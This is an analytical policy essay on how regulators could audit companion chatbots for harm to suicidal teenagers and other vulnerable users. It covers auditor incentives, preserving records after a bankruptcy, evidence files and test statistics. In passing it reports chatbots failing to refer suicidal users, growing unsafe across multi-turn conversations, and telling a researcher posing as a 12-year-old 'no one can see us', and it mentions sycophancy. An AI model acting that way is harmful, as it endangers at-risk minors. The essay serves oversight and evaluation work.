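An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Even when every auditor is honest, companies can choose the least strict one. Suppose one of five audit firms sincerely believes that briefly mentioning a helpline is an adequate response to a suicidal teenager. Companies looking for an easy audit will hire that firm, and it will grow while the stricter firms lose business.

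Auditors do not always give favourable reports to the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting twice rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, although Pornhub was paying for the audit. But the European Commission can read the full report and act on it, which gives the auditor a reason to be careful. In California, the Attorney General will usually see only a summary.

An experiment in another industry provides good evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true levels were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a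 central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

Regulators could use the same three measures for chatbot audits. Companies would pay into a common fund, the regulator would assign an auditor from a register, and a second team would repeat part of each audit. The main difficulty is that two honest clinicians may disagree about whether a reply was harmful, while a pollution reading can be checked against another instrument. The second team could still check whether the auditor read the right records, counted correctly and reported the failures it found.

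Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. Until there are more, a regulator could let companies choose their own auditors, but bar those auditors from selling them other services, require companies to change auditors every few years, and require the full report to be sent to the regulator and the company at the same time. The last measure would probably help most for its cost, because an auditor is less likely to soften a finding if the regulator might read the underlying evidence.

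### Too few auditors know about children and mental illness

Auditing a chatbot's effects on vulnerable users requires a team with unusually varied skills. It needs people who can check internal controls, people who understand classifiers and models, a clinician who can recognise mania in a transcript, and a specialist in child development who knows how differently an 11-year-old and a 16-year-old may understand the same reply. A company that audits accounts or computer security may have only the first two kinds of expertise.

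Even research teams have had trouble finding the right clinicians. In the SIM-VAIL study, none of the outside doctors who stated their specialty was a psychiatrist. Suitable clinicians are already scarce, and grading transcripts takes time away from their patients.

A regulator could make better use of clinicians by maintaining a shared panel. The panel would grade a few hundred AI replies that are difficult to judge and record its reasons, including where members disagreed. Auditors could use these examples to train their staff and check automated judges, and call on clinicians only for cases the examples did not cover. Every audit could share the panel's blind spots, so the panel's members should change regularly and include people who have been through a crisis.

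It would also help if regulators required auditors to disclose their job titles, expertise and credentials. The FTC asked companies for the same information about the people who assessed their chatbots. Readers of an audit would then at least know whether anyone on the team was qualified to judge a conversation with a psychotic user.

### What happens to the records when a company fails?

All these arrangements assume that the company still exists when someone asks for its records. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 while facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In the sale that followed, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the first bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and users' chat histories, on condition that the records could be transferred without asking users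 again.

TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said in announcing the result that the service will continue and user data will move with it, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not be transferred.

Keeping children's conversations away from the buyer protects the children's privacy, but those conversations may also be the best evidence of what the chatbots said to them. If Character.AI's remaining managers delete the records, families and investigators might never find out. If the managers keep them, someone has to pay for secure storage at a company with no business and few staff. The court could resolve this by ordering an independent custodian to hold the records under seal and release them only for a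 lawsuit or an official investigation.

Safety records need separate treatment because a buyer may have no use for them. A buyer also has some reason to leave them behind, since they could be damaging. Test results, launch approvals, classifier thresholds and staff warnings contain little personal information about users, so privacy is a weak reason to destroy them. The employees who could explain these records will probably have found other jobs.

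Copies of some records may survive elsewhere. Character.AI's maker was one of the seven companies in the FTC's study, so the agency may hold its answers and supporting documents. Brinsa also describes a public court filing from the bankruptcy that includes a conversation between one of the chatbots and a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. The chatbot wrote that "no one can see us".

A company that has been dissolved can't keep audit documents as Adam's Law requires. Regulators could require each operator to deposit a copy of its risk assessments, test results and incident logs with an outside custodian while it is still solvent. This matters most for makers of small companion apps, which are more likely to fail than OpenAI or Google and are exempt from audits in California until 2032.

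## What evidence should a regulator demand?

The most useful records a regulator can request are those that let an outsider follow a single safety claim from the company's first assessment, through its tests, to what happened to real users. The regulator also has to check the company's calculations. Depending on how the company ran its tests, 300 conversations without a failure could mean that a chatbot fails less than 1% of the time, or only that it fails less than 22% of the time.

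### A model evidence file

The file below is for a hypothetical companion app whose operator claims that it refers suicidal teenagers to help.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Good version | Poor version | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment dated before release | Did the company consider the risk in time? | Signed on 3 March for a launch on 20 March | Undated, and rewritten after a complaint | Compare the version history with the launch record |
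| Harms by group | Who could be hurt, and how badly? | Separate entries for ages 13 to 15, ages 16 to 17 and adults in crisis | One "medium" rating for everyone | Compare the groups with age data and complaints |
| Test set with named authors and a pass mark fixed in advance (synthesis) | Could staff have chosen an easy test? | Two clinicians wrote the scenarios; managers set the pass mark in February | Staff chose the pass mark after seeing the scores | Inspect time stamps and ask for every run |
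| Raw results, including failures | What lies behind the score? | 300 transcripts with grades, including four failures | "98.7% safe" | Regrade a random sample |
| Product-level, multi-turn tests | Is the finished app safe over a whole conversation? | 20-message chats in the app, with persona and memory on | Single questions put to the rented model | Repeat some from a new account |
| Proof that each safeguard works | What does each one contribute? | Failure rates with the classifier on and off | "We use advanced classifiers" | Repeat the comparison on a test copy |
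| Monitoring rates with definitions (synthesis) | How often does harm occur in real use? | A rate with its definition, period and margin of error | "Incidents are extremely rare" | Recount from a sample of logs |
| Incident and complaint logs | What have users already reported? | Date, outcome and time to fix for each case | A monthly total | Trace a complaint the regulator already knows about |
| Rejected safeguards and dissent (synthesis) | What did the company decide not to do? | Each objection with a written reply | "The team was aligned" | Interview staff separately |
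| Named decision-maker | Who could have stopped the release? | A name, a signature and the power to delay | "Approved by the safety team" | Ask for a launch that this person delayed |
| Later revisions | Did the company act on what it learned? | Every version, with reasons for each change | Only the latest version | Compare ratings before and after an incident |

The three rows marked "synthesis" are proposals that combine several sources, not existing requirements. For example, the FTC asked seven companies about rejected safeguards and staff concerns, but it did not require managers to answer each objection in writing at the time.

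Several of the other rows follow Ofcom's *Record-Keeping and Review Guidance* (2026), which covers the risk assessments that British online services must keep. A record should include the date, the people who completed and approved the assessment, a named person responsible for it, the evidence, and an explanation of how existing safeguards changed the risk rating. Companies should write the record when they do the assessment and keep earlier versions, usually for at least three years. The list would suit the many chatbots outside the British rules just as well.

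A company can describe its safety work at length without giving an auditor anything to check. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about Woebot, a mental health chatbot. Woebot's maker described continuous monitoring and accuracy testing but gave no accuracy figures. It also cited annual outside assessments of its privacy standards without making clear who carried them out.

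Proof that safeguards work is often missing too. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reviewed 104 risk assessment records and listed confidence in controls among five areas where online services needed to improve. The best proof is a comparison of results with and without the safeguard. If an app gives dangerous replies in 40 of 1,000 test conversations with its classifier off and 36 with it on, the classifier helps very little, however accurate it looked when tested alone.

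Results for separate groups matter because an average can hide a danger to one group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives this as a reason to study a drug's side effects separately in different kinds of patient. If a chatbot fails 10% of 13-year-olds but only 1% of other users, and one user in 20 is 13, its average failure rate is about 1.5%.

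A company should fix its pass mark before testing and keep a record of every run. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 conversations without a failure. If staff repeat the test 14 times, they have about an even chance of getting at least one run without a failure, and they could publish only that one.

*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, is a good example of how to report failures. Human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) of 1.9% to 6.1%. For Claude alone, they found three in 90, with an interval of 0.7% to 9.4%. *PresenceBench* also discloses that its experimental setup failed in six of 72 cases and the ordinary setup in only one, and notes that the difference could be due to chance.

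Tests must cover whole conversations because chatbots that answer safely at first often give unsafe answers later. In *TAF-MED* (2026), simulated users told chatbots that they intended to treat themselves. The share of answers that were unsafe rose from 26% at the first turn to 63% at the second, and 72% of the 4,000 conversations contained at least one unsafe answer. One model gave fewer unsafe first answers than GPT-5.4 Mini, but when its first answer was safe, it gave an unsafe one later in 96% of conversations, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

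### How many clean tests are enough?

If a chatbot's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%. For more than about 30 tests, it is close to:

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

Running 300 tests with no failures supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and running 3,000 with no failures supports the claim that it is below 0.1%. Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds two questions that apply equally to chatbots: how thoroughly did the researchers look for harm, and how many people did they study, for how long?

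A company can still support a claim of "below 1%" after finding a failure, but it needs to test more conversations. It needs about 475 with one failure and about 630 with two. The company must choose the number in advance, because otherwise staff could keep testing until the figures looked good.

A company needs many more test conversations if the regulator wants a separate failure rate for each harm and age band. Eight harms across three age bands make 24 combinations, which require 7,200 conversations at 300 each. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% for every combination would take 72,000. If the company instead spread 300 conversations across all 24 combinations, each would get 12 or 13, and the failure rate for any one of them could be as high as 22%.

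Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the volume of use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by that volume. If teenagers have 50,000 conversations about suicide with a chatbot each month, even a 0.1% failure rate means 50 failures a month.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that no practical number of scripted tests would provide much evidence that a model is safe from very rare failures. Skilled red-teaming can help. In one of Kaur's illustrations, testers would break an unsafe model nine times in ten but a safe one only once in ten. One failed attempt by these testers is as informative as about 4,400 scripted tests that find no harm, for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. Before relying on such a result, a regulator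 would need evidence that the testers are that skilled, which it could perhaps get by giving them chatbots with known faults.

### Why a clean result can mean less than it seems

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the tests are independent. Ten conversations with the same simulated 14-year-old are not, because a chatbot that handles her well once will probably do so again. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, scores for repeated conversations between the same simulated user and chatbot had an intraclass correlation of 0.75. On this scale, 0 means that repeats are no more alike than any other conversations and 1 means that they are identical. A standard adjustment is:

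effective number of tests = conversations ÷ (1 + (conversations per person − 1) × correlation)

If a company tests 30 simulated people in ten conversations each, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.75, the 300 conversations provide only about as much information as 39 independent ones. The true correlation for a single product could be lower, since the 0.75 includes differences between chatbots. But a company whose tests all passed can't measure the correlation from its own results, so it is reasonable to be cautious and assume a high one.

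This problem affects ordinary evaluations too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one popular test tripled when he accounted for groups of related questions. He recommends publishing the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that running each prompt 100 times revealed failures that a few runs would have missed. Even at the least random setting, about 5.5% of replies failed. A company should therefore repeat the most dangerous conversations as well as test many different simulated people.

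An imperfect judge weakens the result further. If the judge misses a fifth of failures, the upper limit for 300 apparently clean tests becomes 3 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, and the company needs 375 tests to support "below 1%". When the judge does find failures, a company can use the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend. In terms of failures, it is:

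true failure rate = (reported failure rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of good replies that the judge rejects. If a judge rejects 4% of all replies, including 80% of the bad ones and none of the good ones, the true failure rate is 5%.

To find the catch rate, people must grade some of the same replies. Suppose they identify 50 failures and the judge caught 40 of them. The catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%, and at 66% the 300 clean tests would show only that the failure rate is below 1.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections can become unstable when the human-graded sample is small, and can mislead when the sample differs from the real test. For example, a judge might catch blunt threats of suicide but miss most indirect ones, so a sample with too many blunt threats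 would overstate its catch rate.

| How the company ran its 300 clean conversations | What they support |
|---|---|
| 300 different simulated people, perfect judge | Failure rate below 1% |
| 300 different people, judge misses a fifth of failures | Below 1.25% |
| 30 people, ten conversations each, perfect judge | Below about 8% |
| 30 people, ten conversations each, judge misses a fifth | Below about 10% |
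| Spread across 24 combinations of harm and age, perfect judge | Below about 22% for any one combination |

### Auditing one claim from start to finish

The operator of the hypothetical app says that its chatbot refers suicidal teenagers to help, and that it passed all 300 of its tests. The auditor begins with the internal policy, which requires the chatbot to give a local crisis line in the same reply whenever a user aged 13 to 17 expresses suicidal thoughts, and sets a target of 99%. The policy is precise enough to test, but it protects only teenagers whose age the operator knows.

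The test results are weaker than the operator suggests. Staff used 30 simulated teenagers ten times each, with a judge that misses a fifth of failures, so the results support a failure rate below about 10%, not 1%. All 30 teenagers also say outright that they want to die, and none mentions a plan. A chatbot may react differently to a user who has one. In tests by Liao and colleagues, the three Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, but in only 17% to 28% when users had a plan. A fair test would need simulated teenagers with and without a plan, including some who only hint at how they feel.

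Next, the auditor examines real conversations. Last month the operator's classifier flagged 20,000 conversations with teenagers. The auditor reads 400 of them, chosen at random, and judges that 320 contain suicidal thoughts. The chatbot gave a crisis line at the right moment in 288 of those 320, or 90% (95% confidence interval 86% to 93%).

Flagged conversations are probably the easier ones, because the operator's system has already detected a possible problem. The auditor therefore also reads 500 of the 60,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold. Of these, 25 contain suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot gave a crisis line in five of those. Scaled up to all 60,000, this suggests about 3,000 conversations with suicidal thoughts, including about 2,400 in which the chatbot gave no crisis line. Adding these to the scaled-up flagged sample gives a very different result from the flagged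 sample alone.

| Last month's conversations | With suicidal thoughts | With a crisis line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 flagged | 16,000 | 14,400 | 90% |
| 60,000 just below the threshold | 3,000 | 600 | 20% |
| Both groups | 19,000 | 15,000 | 79% |

The 79% is a rough estimate because the second row depends on just 25 conversations. It also leaves out teenagers who registered as adults and those whose messages scored even lower. But it is far enough from 99% to show that the operator has missed its target.

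The auditor reads the failures to help explain them. Most involve remarks such as "i won't be around for my birthday", which the test set did not include. The auditor also reads the replies that followed each successful referral to check whether any were dangerous.

The operator lowers its threshold and rewrites the chatbot's instructions. For the re-test, the auditor creates 300 new simulated teenagers and keeps them secret. Each has one conversation in the app itself, through a teenager's account with the persona and memory on, and people grade every reply. The auditor also adds 100 simulated teenagers who are sad but not suicidal, to check whether the chatbot makes unnecessary referrals.

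The app fails to refer two of the 300 simulated suicidal teenagers. The upper limit on its failure rate is about 2%, so it has improved greatly but hasn't been shown to meet the 99% target. A month later, the auditor samples the logs again to see whether real teenagers have benefited.

The auditor should report this finding narrowly, stating the version, the dates and both rates. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. This one should lapse when the operator replaces the model or changes the persona's instructions.

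### Would these demands do more harm than good?

Critics of risk assessments often say that companies produce documents instead of safer products, and they have some evidence. The Molly Rose Foundation points out that no social media platform rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm and depression under Britain's rules. Such low ratings are useful only if someone compares them with the logs. A regulator with few staff would therefore do better to demand five items and check them all than to collect 11 and read none closely.

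Even thorough checks can't yet rule out deliberate deception by a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance and describes the top two as infeasible for now. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception.

Scrutiny may discourage companies from looking for harm. In New Mexico, the court relied partly on Meta's own research into grooming and problematic use of Instagram. A company that had never done the research would have given the state less evidence. A manager who notices this might cancel the next study, or ask staff to report the results by phone instead of in writing. It is hard to know how often this happens, because studies that were never run leave few records.

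A regulator could best respond by requiring a minimum set of tests and penalising a missing result more heavily than a poor one that the company promptly fixed. This would work for known harms, such as encouraging suicide, but not for harms that nobody has thought to list. For example, OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 did not include one for sycophancy.

Companies need some protection if they are to explore unfamiliar risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes limited legal "safe harbours" for good-faith safety research and audits, provided that auditors follow good practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. A regulator could extend this to internal studies by waiving its penalty for a problem that a company found itself, reported within 30 days and acted on. The waiver should not affect claims by injured families, or protect a company that found a problem and carried on regardless.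 Some managers would probably still prefer not to know about problems, since a lawsuit can cost far more than a regulator's penalty.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold evidence. The date of an assessment, the name of the person who approved it and a list of complaints reveal almost nothing about how to build a model. Thresholds and persona instructions are more sensitive, but an auditor can read them on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets on similar terms with financial auditors and potential buyers.

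Demanding monitoring rates and log samples reduces users' privacy. A regulator can limit this by using simulated users wherever they would provide the evidence it needs, and by asking for counts before transcripts. It should also avoid making companies collect more data just to complete the file. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects to age checks for all users partly because they force chatbots to collect more personal information. She prefers a signal that parents can set on a child's device. An operator could use that signal to divide its results by age, but would miss children whose parents never turned it on.

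Clinicians also disagree about what a good reply is, as the doctors' ratings for *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* showed. But they agree more on some questions than others. Six experts reviewed 24 definitions for Liao and colleagues, and at least five of them accepted each of 22. The two disputed definitions concerned early signs of risk and replies that take the place of professional care. Applying a definition is harder than accepting it, but people can sometimes apply one consistently. In *PresenceBench*, the raters judged whether replies fell below a minimum standard of safety, and they disagreed on one of the 360 cases. Two people who each failed 13 replies at random would have disagreed on about 25.

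A regulator can therefore set firm limits on clear failures, such as giving a suicide method or telling a child to keep self-harm secret, and leave room for judgement about tone. For disputed cases, a company can report its results under more than one definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses three definitions, the strictest of which counts only harmful replies. If a chatbot passes under one definition and fails under another, the regulator at least knows that the result depends on a clinical choice.

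The last objection is cost. Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce a patchwork of rules that complicates compliance without protecting children, and recommends encouraging industry standards. A common evidence file would reduce duplicated work, because a company could send the same tests and logs to several regulators. Voluntary standards alone look less promising. JCOTS concluded from the history of social media that companies' voluntary commitments had been largely ineffective and that a lack of public information had delayed action.

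### What should a small operator have to provide?

The tests can be inexpensive to run. If a simulated conversation costs 20 cents to run and grade automatically, all 7,200 cost $1,440. Human review is the main expense. A clinician who spends ten minutes on each of 300 transcripts needs 50 hours, which comes to $7,500 at $150 an hour. The statistical analysis need not cost much, since *evalci* (2026) describes a ready-made software library that accounts for repeated tests of the same item.

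In Britain, Ofcom's *Children's risk assessment guidance and children's risk profiles* already expects enhanced evidence, such as product tests, from only some kinds of company. The law firm Wiggin hopes that Ofcom will expect less of much smaller or less risky services, but cautions that this is not guaranteed.

For companion apps, product tests should be part of the minimum, because these apps performed so badly in independent tests. A small operator could reasonably provide:

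- a dated assessment of a few pages, with harms by group, a named decision-maker and all later versions;
- transcripts and grades from 300 varied simulated people for each of the gravest harms, tested in the app itself;
- proof that crisis referrals and any settings for children work;
- a log of complaints and serious incidents, with what the operator did about each.

For an app that allows teenagers, the most serious harms would include encouraging suicide and having sexual conversations with minors. The operator could rely on the model developer's test results for how the model handles general medical advice, but it would have to test its own characters and memory. It should not normally need separate results for all 24 combinations of harm and age, a panel of clinicians, or a precise estimate of how many users are in crisis.

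Apps with few users are easier to monitor. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. At that rate, an app with 5,000 teenage users would have seven or eight such users a week. The rate may well be higher on a companion app, but one trained employee could probably still read every flagged conversation, which no large company can do.

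A regulator should ask for more evidence if the tests reveal serious failures, a user comes to harm, or the app grows quickly, whatever its revenue. If an operator can't afford to test how its romantic characters treat 14-year-olds, it can keep those characters switched off for teenagers until it can.
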